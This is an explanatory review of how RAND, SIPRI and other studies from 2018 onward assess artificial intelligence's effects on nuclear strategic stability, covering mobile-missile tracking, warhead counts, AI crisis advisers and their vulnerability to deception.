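# How published frameworks assess AI's effects on strategic stability, 2018 to 2026

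## What strategic stability means and how a technology can change it

Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear-armed rivals have no strong incentive to strike first, escalate a conflict or build up their forces. The idea comes from American nuclear strategy in the early Cold War, especially the work of the economist Thomas Schelling. Analysts now usually judge new weapons by it, calling a weapon stabilizing if it weakens those incentives and destabilizing if it strengthens them. Since 2018, research institutes and scholars in the United States, Europe and China have applied the same test to artificial intelligence (AI), asking which military uses make nuclear war more or less likely.

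People who use the term "strategic stability" do not agree on what it means. Washington and Moscow first agreed on a common use of it in a joint statement in June 1990, according to *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025), a study by the PIR Center, a Russian research institute. The Obama administration later made strategic stability the centrepiece of its nuclear relations with Russia and China, but the Carnegie Endowment (2013) noted that experts still disagreed about what it meant and whether it was a sound basis for policy.

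*Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, a study by Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues (2020) for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes three definitions of strategic stability. The narrowest requires that no state have an incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to enlarge its nuclear force. A broader one requires the absence of armed conflict between nuclear-armed states, and the broadest requires peaceful and harmonious relations. The study uses the first. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Trinkunas and Lin, 2026) uses a still narrower definition, under which rivals deter each other and have no rational reason to escalate to nuclear use during a conflict. That definition does not cover arms build-ups. Chinese scholars also dispute the Western definitions. The definition chosen affects whether a technology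 counts as destabilizing. If a patrol drone provokes a brief exchange of fire at sea between nuclear-armed states, stability has failed under SIPRI's two broader definitions but may be intact under the narrow one.

### The kinds of stability and how they conflict

Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, split strategic stability by time scale. First-strike stability concerns an ordinary day: no state can attack out of the blue without expecting devastating retaliation. Crisis stability concerns the hours or days of a confrontation, and it holds when the crisis puts little pressure on leaders to escalate or to use weapons before losing them. Arms race stability concerns years and decades. It holds when neither side sees an advantage to gain, or a gap to close, by building more or new weapons. (SIPRI's "crisis stability" is wider, since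 it covers any incentive to strike first, crisis or no crisis.)

A measure that helps with one of these can weaken another, and automatic retaliation is the standard example. Late in the Cold War, the Soviet Union reportedly considered a system, nicknamed Dead Hand, that would fire its surviving missiles at the United States after a first strike if the system could not reach the political leadership. This is close to ideal for first-strike stability, because an attacker could not avoid retaliation by killing the leadership.

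The same machine would be dangerous in a confrontation like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Both sides would be moving nuclear forces to signal resolve, which makes a misstep more likely, and their leaders would need room to back down. A machine that retaliates whether the government has been destroyed or a telephone line has merely failed takes away that room. Geist and Lohn call large automatic retaliation in these circumstances "a recipe for disaster". Moscow seems to have reached the same conclusion. It rejected the fully automatic version in favor of Perimetr, which passes launch authority to commanders in the field and keeps a human in the loop. Russian media report that Perimetr still exists and uses some kind of AI.

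Arms race stability and crisis stability are connected too. Around 2000, Moscow expected to rely on mobile missiles and scrap its large silo-based ones. According to Geist and Lohn, Russian leaders then began to worry that the United States could find the mobile missiles, so they invested in the Sarmat, a new silo-based missile that carries several warheads. Silos don't move, so undefended missiles in them would probably not survive a first strike. Russia would have to launch them while the attack was under way, which creates pressure to strike first in a crisis.

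### Forces that can retaliate, and the systems that command them

Strategic stability depends on second-strike capability, meaning forces that can survive a nuclear attack and retaliate. If both sides have it, and each knows that the other does, neither gains by shooting first. Counterforce attacks threaten this capability by targeting an opponent's nuclear forces rather than its cities. Weapons long ago became accurate enough to threaten fixed silos, so the United States, Russia and China put missiles on submarines or mobile launchers, which are safer because they are hard to find.

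A missile that survives an attack is useless if nobody can order its launch. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) are the people, sensors, links and procedures through which a state controls its nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (Arceneaux, 2023) points out that much writing on nuclear strategy treats a secure second strike as easy to obtain, and that weak command systems undermine this assumption.

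Nuclear command systems also support conventional war. Entanglement is the overlap of nuclear and conventional forces or command systems, so that an attack on one threatens the other. Acton (2018), in *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and-Control Capabilities*, gives an example in which Russia fires non-nuclear ballistic missiles at targets in Europe and American defences shoot them down. Russia then attacks the American early-warning system to blind those defences. But that system also warns of nuclear attack on the United States, which may conclude that Russia is clearing the way for a limited nuclear strike. American attacks on Chinese or Russian command systems could also look like the start of an effort to disarm the target. The target might respond by dispersing its mobile missiles, which the United States could interpret as aggression.

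Kroenig and Massa, in the Atlantic Council's *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?* (2021), give reasons to worry less about systems that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. They observe that states have both used and attacked such systems without a nuclear war following. They add that an attacker unsure which targets are nuclear will find a disarming strike harder to plan, and may leave the ambiguous ones alone. Their point about the record so far is reasonable, but that record includes no major war between the United States and Russia or China.

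### Escalation and the security dilemma

RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), by Forrest Morgan and colleagues, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. Participants escalate deliberately to win, to avoid losing or to send a warning. Escalation is inadvertent when a participant plans an act but does not foresee that it will escalate the conflict, usually because only the opponent considers the threshold significant. Accidental escalation results from an act nobody planned, such as a crew bombing the wrong target.

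Different kinds of escalation need different remedies. Threats and defences may deter a deliberate escalation, but they do nothing to prevent one caused by misunderstanding, for which each side has to make its thresholds clear. Preventing accidental escalation requires training, discipline and sensible rules of engagement. So claiming that an AI tool "raises the risk of escalation" is not much use without specifying which kind.

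The MIT Center for International Studies' *Wars Are Not Accidents* argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare, and that history has few examples of conflicts that began without policymakers' authorization. This argument counts strongly against scenarios of purely accidental war, but less against Acton's scenarios, in which leaders authorize every strike and misjudge how the other side will interpret it.

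In 1951 the political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" for this sort of misreading, in which the steps one state takes to feel safer make another feel less safe. The second state reacts, and the first may end up no better off. Russia's Status-6, a nuclear-powered underwater drone with an enormous warhead, is a good example. Russian television revealed it in 2015 in a supposedly accidental leak. Geist and Lohn think Moscow probably conceived it as a last-resort means of retaliation that could steer itself around American defences, but Western observers saw a doomsday weapon.

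Boulanin and colleagues argue that AI makes the dilemma worse than most technologies do. Inspectors can count missiles and warheads, but AI is software that can improve almost any weapon or sensor, so a rival faces "a moving target".

### From an AI application to a nuclear risk

A computer program changes strategic stability only by influencing decisions to launch an attack, escalate a conflict or build weapons. The published analyses describe several ways it can do so.

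AI most obviously affects strategic stability by changing what a force can do. For example, if software can reliably find mobile missile launchers in satellite and radar images, a counterforce strike becomes more practical, and the owner of the launchers can no longer count on retaliating. In a crisis, that owner has a reason to fire early, or at least to scatter the launchers, which the opponent may misread. Similar software can also make retaliation more certain by detecting an attack sooner or protecting command networks from intruders.

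A technology can also change what is worth attacking. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, gives an example from outside AI. Early-warning satellites are probably the best means of detecting the launch of long-range gliding missiles. If the United States deployed such missiles with conventional warheads, Russia's warning satellites would gain a role in conventional war that they may never have had, giving the United States a reason to attack them. If a state that plans to launch its nuclear missiles under attack lost these satellites, it could fear that it must use those missiles or lose them.

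A technology can change strategic stability even if it doesn't work, because what a rival believes about a force can be enough. Geist and Lohn hold that AI's effect on nuclear strategy depends at least as much on adversaries' perceptions as on real capability, and that a system that almost works might be more dangerous than one that does. They cite missile defence, which fed arms competition even where the technology was not viable. Beliefs about AI are also hard to correct from outside, because an autonomous drone looks much like a remotely piloted one. Users' trust in a new technology changes too, and the political scientist Michael Horowitz has developed a theory about how this happens.

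A technology can also affect stability by changing how much time leaders have to decide. According to Trinkunas and Lin, many new technologies shorten that time and increase the amount of data leaders must absorb, and people under that pressure fall back on mental shortcuts. Boulanin and colleagues describe a paradox in which commanders adopt machine learning to make better decisions when time is short, but this speeds up war and leaves them with less time than before. Decision time also depends on a state's nuclear forces and launch plans. A state that plans to launch its land-based missiles on warning of an attack gives its leaders minutes, whatever software they use, while one that relies on submarines can wait. Good surveillance may also give leaders more time by showing a crisis as it develops.

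Finally, a technology can change the likelihood of error. Machines fail, and operators make mistakes. Operators may accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, a tendency called automation bias, or distrust a system that is right. Trinkunas and Lin describe a case from the Cuban missile crisis in which a bear set off the intruder alarm at a base near Duluth, Minnesota, and the alert spread to other bases in the region. At Volk airfield in Wisconsin, the alert mistakenly triggered the alarm for the start of a war. An officer recognized the mistake before nuclear-armed interceptors took off. The case did not involve AI, but the aircraft were stopped because a person doubted the alarm, and automation bias makes that kind of doubt less likely.

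One application can affect stability through several of these routes at once. Early-warning software might give leaders ten more minutes and also persuade them to believe a false alarm. Much of the disagreement between the published assessments is about which route matters most.

### Which AI?

"AI" is an umbrella term, and the assessments are easier to follow with its parts kept separate:

- Image recognition picks objects out of pictures, and sensor fusion combines readings from several sensors into a single picture. They matter mainly for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), and so for finding and hitting nuclear forces.
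- Autonomous vehicles carry out tasks without human input in the air, on the water or under it. They can search for submarines, carry weapons, or simply turn up somewhere and leave the other side guessing about their purpose.
- A decision-support system analyses information or recommends actions while a human decides. It needs no connection to a launcher to matter.
- Language models are programs trained on very large amounts of text, which answer questions and draft plans in ordinary language. They came into general use only after the earliest of these studies.

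Trinkunas and Lin warn that AI decision aids can "hallucinate", or produce false statements that sound confident. They add that there have been very few nuclear crises, so developers may have to supplement the training data with material from simulations and wargames, and a system trained this way may misjudge a real crisis.

The studies also differ in the level of AI capability they cover. In 2020, Boulanin and colleagues considered only narrow AI, software that does particular tasks. They expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, to remain science fiction for the foreseeable future. Within five years, analysts at some of the leading institutes were treating AGI as a planning problem. Their work concerns the successors of today's frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

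### What a framework consists of

In this field, a framework is a method for classifying things by their effect on strategic stability. These are usually applications of AI, but sometimes scenarios or relations between particular states. Analysts use evidence to test each item against some version of strategic stability, then classify it as stabilizing, destabilizing, or dependent on conditions, which careful analysts name.

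Evidence is the weak part of these frameworks. Nobody has observed a nuclear war between states armed with AI, so authors rely on expert workshops, government documents, past false alarms and the logic of deterrence. Geist and Lohn's study and SIPRI's both drew heavily on workshops, which are good for identifying ways AI could affect stability but provide poor evidence of how often those effects would occur.

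The main frameworks come from a few institutions. The RAND Corporation is an American research organization that has long studied nuclear strategy, and SIPRI is its nearest European counterpart on this subject. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Brookings Institution are think tanks in Washington. Horowitz wrote on automation with Paul Scharre, an analyst at CNAS, and Cai Cuihong is among the Chinese scholars who have written on AI and stability.

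| Date | Framework | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | RAND (Geist and Lohn) | AI that tracks missiles or advises leaders |
| 2019 | Horowitz and Scharre | Automation in nuclear forces |
| From 2019 | Chinese scholars, among them Cai | AI and strategic stability |
| 2020 | SIPRI (Boulanin and colleagues) | Machine learning and autonomy in nuclear and related forces |
| 2025 | SIPRI, later work | Military AI outside nuclear weapon systems |
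| 2025 | CNAS | AI in the rivalry of the United States, China and Russia |
| Mid-2020s | Brookings | Human control and the US-China dialogue |
| From 2025 | RAND and CNAS | Far more capable AI |

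## RAND's 2018 study: finding mobile missiles and advising leaders

Geist and Lohn, a historian of Russia and an electrical engineer, published the earliest of these frameworks in 2018. The only uses of AI they examine closely are finding mobile missile launchers and advising leaders in a crisis. They argue that each could weaken or strengthen strategic stability, depending on how well the software works, how well rivals think it works, and whether someone can trick it.

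On Geist and Lohn's test, AI is destabilizing if it casts doubt on retaliation at some level of conflict, even if it doesn't make a nuclear war winnable. American promises to defend allies are clearly vulnerable to such doubt, since the United States would be risking its own cities to protect another country's. They cite Denis Healey, a British defence minister during the Cold War, who reckoned that five per cent credibility of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, while the Europeans needed ninety-five per cent to feel safe.

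### Three workshops and four futures

RAND held three workshops in May and June 2017 to ask how AI might affect nuclear security by 2040. Sixteen people, many of them RAND researchers, met in Santa Monica on 1 May. The organizers assumed that geopolitics is easier to predict than AI, so they gave participants political scenarios and asked which AI tools the nuclear powers in each would want. In one scenario, Russia gains a clear lead in strategic weapons after the New START treaty collapses. In another, Pakistan gets India to withdraw an invading force by using tactical nuclear weapons.

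The second workshop, in San Francisco on 25 May, had 19 participants. Seven described themselves as working in AI, five in national security, three in both and four in neither. Fifteen people came to the last workshop, in Arlington, Virginia, on 9 June. Eight of them focused on nuclear issues and five on AI, mostly on the policy side, and the group included officials from the Army, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the State Department. The group's task was to say how it would handle the problems the earlier groups had raised.

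Geist and Lohn report that participants appeared to agree that advanced AI could severely compromise strategic stability, but not on how or why, even within the same profession. This agreement is limited, because someone who fears that AI will find every missile and someone who fears that it will fail at the worst moment can both call it dangerous while predicting very different things. The Santa Monica group also held that every destabilizing technology has a stabilizing counter, which seems at odds with the view that AI could severely compromise stability.

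Participants described four ways AI might develop. It might become superintelligent and far surpass people, perhaps within hours of learning to improve itself. It might make one large jump and then reach the limits of its hardware, which Geist and Lohn call a limited breakout. It might improve steadily, with gains that seem mundane at the time but add up to astonishing progress over two decades. Or it might level off once current techniques mature.

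The study's conclusions concern AI that beats people at many complex tasks but still makes mistakes, which is roughly what both a limited breakout and steady progress would produce. It mostly sets aside the extremes. If AI stalls early, the nuclear balance stays roughly as it is. If superintelligence arrives, it either saves humanity from nuclear war or destroys it by one of many available methods, and nuclear strategy hardly matters. The study's brief treatment of superintelligence has aged less well than the rest, and RAND's later work on AGI gives very capable systems far more attention.

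### Complacents, Alarmists and Subversionists

Experts who expected fallible AI still disagreed about what it would do to nuclear security, and Geist and Lohn sort them into three camps.

The Complacents think that AI will change little beyond efficiency and transparency. They argue, mostly on technical grounds, that nobody can collect enough data on launchers and that no program will reliably tell a real missile from a decoy, even by 2040. They also think that advising on nuclear escalation is such a broad problem that a machine could outperform people at it only if it outperformed them at thinking in general. Geist and Lohn suspect that their workshops underrepresented this camp, because the AI engineers who came were probably more interested in safety than most of their colleagues.

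Alarmists expect AI to expose nuclear forces, or to fail when someone relies on it. Some had experience of earlier attempts to write algorithms for related purposes. The results were inept and ignored the emotional and ethical sides of a decision, which left some participants uncomfortable with combining AI and nuclear weapons at all. Alarmists also argue that a tracking system does harm as soon as a rival believes it works, because a state that expects to lose its missiles may strike first or build more.

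Subversionists emphasize how easily people can trick machine learning, and their view can imply that AI either strengthens or weakens stability. A state that is confident it can fool a rival's tracking software can trust its second-strike forces again, which restores stability. But it may think it can get away with a first strike if it is confident of fooling the rival's early-warning software.

In San Francisco, one subgroup, mostly nuclear specialists, concluded that AI could track and target an adversary's retaliatory forces. Another subgroup disagreed. Its members included a prominent expert on generative adversarial networks, a technique in which one neural network learns to make fakes that a second network fails to detect. This subgroup thought that most machine learning is inherently vulnerable to such fakes, so states could use them to hide their launchers. The Arlington group later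 suggested attacking the sensors and communications links instead of the AI. It reached no consensus on the fakes, possibly because few people there knew the technique. The San Francisco subgroup most confident in tracking software consisted mainly of people from outside AI, which slightly weakens the Alarmists' case.

### How many warheads one launcher takes

An attacker who has lost track of a mobile launcher can only bombard the area it patrols, which is impractical unless that area can be narrowed. To narrow it, Cold War planners used intelligence about patterns in Soviet missile movements. In the late 1980s, the United States also tried AI in the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment, which used expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists) to turn reconnaissance data into nuclear targeting plans for B-2 bomber crews. The AI of the time struggled with such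 work, but Geist and Lohn think newer image recognition and sensor fusion may succeed.

The study's numbers come from a model in unpublished work by two RAND researchers, Brien Alkire and Jim Powers. The model combines the limits of sensors and image processing with the speed of each weapon and the distance at which it destroys a launcher. Even if a sensor spots a launcher, software identifies it correctly, and the attacker fires at once, the launcher keeps driving while the weapon is in the air. The longer the flight, the larger the area where the launcher could be at impact, and the attacker has to cover all of it.

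A thermonuclear warhead can destroy a launcher kilometres away, but with a flight time of ten minutes, an attacker still needs three W88s (the 475-kiloton warheads on American Trident II submarine missiles) or five 100-kiloton W76s to cover one launcher. One or two accurate nuclear cruise missiles fired from close by can do the same. If the flight lasts only a few minutes, even conventional weapons become an option, which matters because a threat to use them is much easier to believe than a threat to start a nuclear war.

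A simplified calculation, which is not RAND's model, shows why the distance a launcher can travel matters so much. Let v be the launcher's speed, t the time since the attacker last knew its position, and r the distance at which one weapon destroys it. The launcher is somewhere in a circle with radius vt and area π(vt)². Each weapon covers an area of πr², so the attacker needs at least (vt/r)² weapons, rounded up, to cover the circle. The true number is usually higher, because several small circles can't cover a large one without overlapping. Since the time is squared, halving it cuts the minimum to a quarter.

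Geist and Lohn give no speed for the launcher. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, worked through the same problem using public figures for the DF-31, a Chinese missile carried on a vehicle that weighs about 56 tonnes loaded. He assumed a 14-minute flight and a lethal radius of 2.875 kilometres for a 100-kiloton warhead. The table shows his results next to the minimum from the formula.

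| Launcher speed | Distance in 14 minutes | Minimum from (vt/r)² | Li's count, average roads | Li's count, dense roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 4.7 km | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 40 km/h | 9.3 km | 11 | 8 | 16 |
| 90 km/h | 21 km | 54 | 40 | 80 |

Li's figures for average roads fall below the formula's minimum because his launchers keep to standard roads. China then had 0.17 kilometres of standard road per square kilometre, so an attacker could ignore much of the land between them. On a very dense road network, the attacker would have to cover all the land, and the overlap between explosions pushes Li's count above the minimum.

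For a launcher moving at 40 km/h, cutting the delay from 14 minutes to seven lowers the formula's minimum from 11 warheads to three. With a three-minute delay, the launcher travels only two kilometres and one warhead is enough. With RAND's flight time of ten minutes and Li's lethal radius, the minimum is two warheads at 20 km/h and six at 40 km/h, so RAND's figure of five W76s looks plausible for a heavy truck.

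AI can shorten the part of the delay spent interpreting images and help a weapon correct its course, but it can't cut a missile's flight time across an ocean to three minutes. Geist and Lohn conclude that a credible threat to mobile launchers requires weapons based very near them, even if the tracking software is fairly sophisticated. Opportunities to attack would then last only minutes, which would put pressure on the attacker to take one when it came. If the launchers' owner saw such weapons appear around its borders, it might decide that it had to use its missiles or lose them.

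States could therefore make an arms control agreement, with verification, not to base such weapons within a certain distance of mobile launchers. Inspectors would have a much better chance of checking where weapons are based than what a rival's software can do.

Li's figures are less reassuring for a small nuclear power. He assumed that China would have about 20 of these missiles. Even at 80 warheads per missile, destroying them all would take 1,600 warheads, fewer than the 1,632 W76s the United States then had deployed on submarines. At RAND's rate of five warheads per launcher, it would take 100. An attacker willing to use nuclear weapons on that scale would not need nearby bases if it knew where the launchers were.

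### Keeping track of the launchers

An attacker would have to know where all the mobile missiles were at roughly the same time, which is hard. Li examined an American plan for radar satellites, assuming a fleet of 21 that could detect moving vehicles on the ground. Radar works through cloud and darkness but not through buildings. He estimated that a satellite would have less than a one-in-four chance of detecting a launcher moving along a street of three-storey buildings, and almost no chance on a road lined with trees. This kind of radar registers only movement, so it would lose a launcher that stopped.

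MacDonald, in *Hide and Seek* (2021), a doctoral thesis at MIT, simulated fleets of radar satellites. He found that tracking launchers would take 50 or more satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars, and that cheap countermeasures would still work against them. Combat experience also favors the hider. Vick, Moore and colleagues report in *Meeting the Challenge of Elusive Ground Targets* (2002) that forces in the Persian Gulf and Kosovo hid among civilian traffic, buildings and woods, and that long-range mobile missiles did particularly well.

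Li and MacDonald studied radar from space, but hopes for AI rest on combining many kinds of sensors. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025) collects statements from people who expect this to succeed. The former American arms negotiator Rose Gottemoeller has warned that ubiquitous sensors and big-data analysis could let states reliably detect each other's retaliatory forces, including submarines, which SIPRI's study covers at more length. James Johnson, who writes on AI and deterrence, thinks AI could make hunting mobile missiles faster, cheaper and more effective.

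Geist's later book, *Deterrence under uncertainty* (2023), argues that AI could have a huge effect on strategic stability even if it never makes retaliatory forces vulnerable. In his review, Lin explains why Geist doubts that more data will expose the launchers. Some of the data will be wrong, and an enemy may have planted some of it, so the software needs a way to decide what to ignore. It can't learn a reliable one from the same doubtful data. More data also requires more computing. Many different situations can fit one set of sensor readings, and the computing needed to work out which is real can grow faster than anyone can add computers, so the answer may come too late, after the launcher has moved.

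Lin admires the book but sees a gap in this argument. The mathematical result applies to the worst case, and real battlefields may be easier. Approximate answers can also take far less computing than exact ones. The gap looks especially important for mobile missiles, because an approximate answer is enough for an attacker whose warheads destroy launchers almost three kilometres from the detonation.

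A stronger reason to doubt that AI will expose mobile missiles is that the side hiding them will respond. A state can test decoys and jamming against its own launchers, while the attacker has to guess what it will face. Lin compares this with the history of radar, which made bombers visible and led air forces to adopt chaff, jamming and low flying. Geist expects AI to be most useful to the hider, through "fog-of-war machines". According to Insight Turkey's review of his book, *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, these include faked images, false radio signals and physical objects designed to fool image-recognition software. Geist's argument is roughly the Subversionist position of 2018, developed at book length.

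### A capability that rivals only have to fear

If hiding missiles stays easier than finding them, the Alarmists have to base their case on how states perceive AI. Geist and Lohn think they can, because AI may be destabilizing by working "just well enough to feed uncertainty". No state can inspect its rival's tracking system, so a state that depends on mobile missiles has to plan for the possibility that the system works. It may build up its forces, or fire early in a crisis, even if the system doesn't work yet.

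Most of the evidence comes from Russia, which returned to large silo-based missiles after it began to doubt the safety of its mobile ones. This is the kind of response one would expect if the argument is right. Geist and Lohn add that Russian military analysts had debated their country's vulnerability in the military press for several years and tended to assume the worst about American capabilities. But those analysts also worried about American precision weapons and other technology. The Russian case therefore shows that fear of a capability can drive a build-up, but not how much of that fear was about AI.

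According to FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), the United States is working on ways to find missiles in North Korea, Iran and elsewhere. Geist and Lohn note that Russia and China fear the same technology could eventually threaten their own forces. Even if the United States is sincere about aiming the system at North Korea, Russia and China would still have to plan for its next version. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union was the main enemy of almost every other nuclear power. There are now nine nuclear powers with several overlapping rivalries, so a system built against one state will alarm others.

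A government whose rivals believe it can destroy their missiles may also win concessions in a crisis without making a threat. This helps explain why states pursue such systems despite the technical difficulty and danger.

Geist and Lohn also suggest that a system that almost works might be more dangerous than one that does. This suggestion is harder to defend. For example, if a state has 20 launchers and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one independently, the chance of destroying all 20 is only about 36 per cent. A cautious attacker would hold back, since at least one missile would probably survive. But the owner can expect to keep only about one missile, and possibly none, so it has a strong reason to launch before the attack lands. If the attacker realizes this, it has a reason to strike first after all.

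A nearly effective system can be dangerous, but a perfect one would put the missiles' owner under at least as much pressure and would tempt the attacker more. If the nearly effective system is more dangerous, it must be for some other reason, perhaps the confusion that follows when neither side knows the odds. Geist and Lohn offer this comparison as a possibility and give no evidence that would settle it.

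Uncertainty can also protect a state. Li describes how China relied on it for years by not disclosing how many missiles it had at fixed sites, so the United States could not be sure of destroying them all. A president who doubts the tracking software has a similar reason not to order a strike. But imperfect tracking software also makes the launchers' owner doubt that they are safe, which creates pressure to use them. Much of the disagreement between Alarmists and their critics is about which doubt will be stronger in a crisis.

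### The trusted adviser

A tracking system can do harm because an adversary overestimates it, while an AI adviser does harm mainly when the country using it trusts it too much.

Geist and Lohn thought it unlikely that anyone would give AI direct control of American launchers, and expected it to gain influence as an adviser instead. They were writing soon after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the world champion at Go. DeepMind had since moved on to Starcraft, a computer game that involves logistics and has a much less tidy set of moves. They thought it reasonable to expect that by 2040 AI would play parts of military wargames better than any person. After that, they thought, commanders would probably give its suggestions at least as much weight as a human adviser's.

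Some participants were convinced that people would never let a computer influence decisions about nuclear war. Others could easily imagine getting used to it, and the difference seemed to be generational. Geist and Lohn worry that people who trust software to choose their driving routes and answer simple emails will also trust it to advise on nuclear war, which has almost nothing in common with either task. In an accompanying magazine article, *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?* (Lohn and Geist, 2018), they wrote that a machine less error-prone than people at handling such conflicts was still far off.

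Such an adviser would have no real nuclear exchange to learn from, but Geist and Lohn point out that human leaders have never seen one either.

The adversary is a bigger problem. In a nuclear crisis, unlike when a driver asks for directions, someone on the other side may want the system's answer to be wrong, and has several ways to make it so. The most familiar is hacking. An intruder can change the data going into the system, or change its advice before it reaches the screen, so that a president reads a recommendation the software never made.

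An adversary can also poison the training data. An insider can swap files, or somebody can plant false examples in a public data set. An adversary can even do it without touching a computer, by behaving in a way that sets a false precedent. A state that scatters its missile launchers every spring and then does nothing could teach the software to treat scattering as routine, even in a year when it isn't.

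The adversary can also wait until the system is in use and manipulate its inputs. Researchers have altered images in ways too small for people to notice, causing software to put them in whatever category the attacker chose. The inputs to an AI nuclear adviser would be harder to control. An adversary might have to move forces in a particular pattern or issue statements in a particular order, without knowing which inputs the software uses. But this kind of attack doesn't require access to the system, so guarding the computer won't prevent it.

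The worst case in the study combines this trick with a first strike. An adversary becomes convinced that it has found a pattern of launches and trajectories that the software will classify as safe, so it attacks, expecting no retaliation. Even if it is wrong, the result is a nuclear war.

Faking or concealing an attack may be harder than this suggests. In a radio interview, KBIA's *A new book asks if AI can cause the kinds of nuclear disasters...* (2023), Geist said that an outsider would still find it pretty difficult to convince Washington and Moscow that each was attacking the other, partly because of how they confirm that an attack is under way. That protection depends on the confirmation process staying independent of the software. Geist and Lohn want any advisory system to be rigorously tested by people trying to fool it, though they accept that testers can only try attacks they think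 of.

In the same KBIA interview, Geist worried that a machine could bargain more ruthlessly than a person, a danger absent from the 2018 study. Thomas Schelling had argued that the more rational side doesn't necessarily win a contest of threats. For example, a negotiator who visibly throws away his hearing aid can no longer hear the other side's threats, so the other side may have to give in. Testing for errors would not catch ruthless bargaining by an AI adviser, because the adviser would be working as designed.

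### When AI could lower the risk

Geist and Lohn also describe ways AI could make nuclear war less likely, including better warning of attacks. A state that fears a disarming strike wants to be able to launch under attack, which is dangerous if its warning system malfunctions, as the Soviet one did in 1983. More reliable warning would let the state keep the threat of retaliation with less risk of launching because of a false alarm. But a government that trusts its software to predict escalation may take risks it would otherwise avoid.

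Better intelligence could also allow smaller arsenals. If states were less able to prepare attacks in secret, threats against an ally would be less plausible, and the ally would need less reassurance that its protector would defend it. The United States could then protect its allies with fewer weapons, which would make its adversaries feel safer. This only works if all sides have equally good intelligence, mean each other no harm, and are right to trust their systems. Geist and Lohn admit that this would take luck. A state that fell behind would probably feel more exposed, and states that really meant each other no harm would have less need for these systems.

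Geist and Lohn's most optimistic idea is to give the adversary a copy of the algorithm that advises on escalation. If both sides knew what it would recommend, neither could easily miscalculate. But the adversary could also use the copy to work out exactly how far it could go before the algorithm recommended escalation, or to look for ways to fool it. Geist and Lohn reply that designers should assume an enemy will get the algorithm anyway and secure it accordingly, an old principle from cryptography. That does more to prevent the adversary from fooling the algorithm than from going right up to the threshold. Even with a copy, the adversary would have to guess what intelligence reports were fed into the algorithm and whether the leader would follow its advice.

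Participants were mostly skeptical about applying arms control to AI itself. Some of the AI researchers thought computing hardware might be a point of control, because only a few factories make the necessary chips, but many others doubted it. Participants were more interested in using AI to verify treaties. One subgroup suggested that a future system could monitor compliance and rule on violations with no human involved. However, a nuclear power seems unlikely to accept an adverse ruling from such a system, since it could accuse its rival of tampering.

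Time may also reduce the risk. Participants agreed that the riskiest period comes just after AI makes something new possible, when errors and misunderstandings are most likely. If that period falls in peacetime, developers can keep improving a system before anyone deploys it, and its users can learn its limits. Eventually it may make fewer mistakes than the people it assists. But governments may feel pressure to deploy it early, and a crisis could come before it is ready. Time is also less likely to help against deception than against ordinary errors, because adversaries will spend the same years learning how to fool the system.

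## SIPRI's 2020 list of stabilizing and destabilizing applications

Geist and Lohn examined two uses of AI in detail. SIPRI's June 2020 study, by Boulanin and colleagues, covers many more. It lists five uses that could strengthen strategic stability and four that could weaken it, then describes how an insecure government might react and how a crisis might end in nuclear war.

SIPRI expected AI's effects on stability to vary by region, depending on how the rivals' forces compare. If a weaker nuclear power uses AI to protect its missiles, its rival can no longer hope to disarm it, which gives both sides a reason for restraint. If the stronger power acquires the same software, the weaker one may stop believing that it can retaliate.

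### Workshops in four countries

To test this idea, Boulanin and colleagues drew on regional workshops in Sweden, China and Sri Lanka, and a cross-regional workshop in New York. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations co-hosted the Beijing workshop on 6 and 7 September 2018. Experts came from China, Japan, South Korea, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. In small groups, they wrote scenarios in which military AI threatens stability and discussed how to prevent them.

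Expert opinion varied by region. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, 2019) collected essays by 14 European and North American experts, who thought that AI mostly worsens risks familiar from the Cold War. Boulanin and colleagues inferred from this that solutions already exist. Saalman (2019) reports in a second volume with the same title that many experts in East Asia saw AI as an equalizer for weaker states. Some liked the idea of machines that decide by objective criteria and avoid human error, especially for a country that fears a disarming first strike. Such a country has much to gain from AI, but it also has a strong reason to install it before it is ready. SIPRI consulted eight experts on South Asia for a third volume.

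Boulanin and colleagues also reviewed the public documents of eight nuclear-armed states, leaving out Israel, which neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons. All eight had made AI a priority but had published very little about its role in their nuclear forces, so the study's two lists are forecasts. The researchers also expected the latest advances to take many years, if not decades, to become military capabilities. That now looks too slow, at least for conventional forces. Five years later, SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025) took the growing use of AI in military systems as its starting point.

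### Five uses that could strengthen stability

Early warning and intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) come first on the list. With machine learning, a surveillance drone could recognize unusual troop or weapons movements itself instead of only sending back pictures. Software could also find connections across large, varied sets of intelligence and help commanders predict what a rival's nuclear forces will do. Autonomous vehicles could keep watch for days, or for months under water, in places too dangerous for a crew. Leaders would have more information sooner, so they would be less likely to act on a bad guess. The United States and the Soviet Union automated attack detection during the Cold War for much the same reason.

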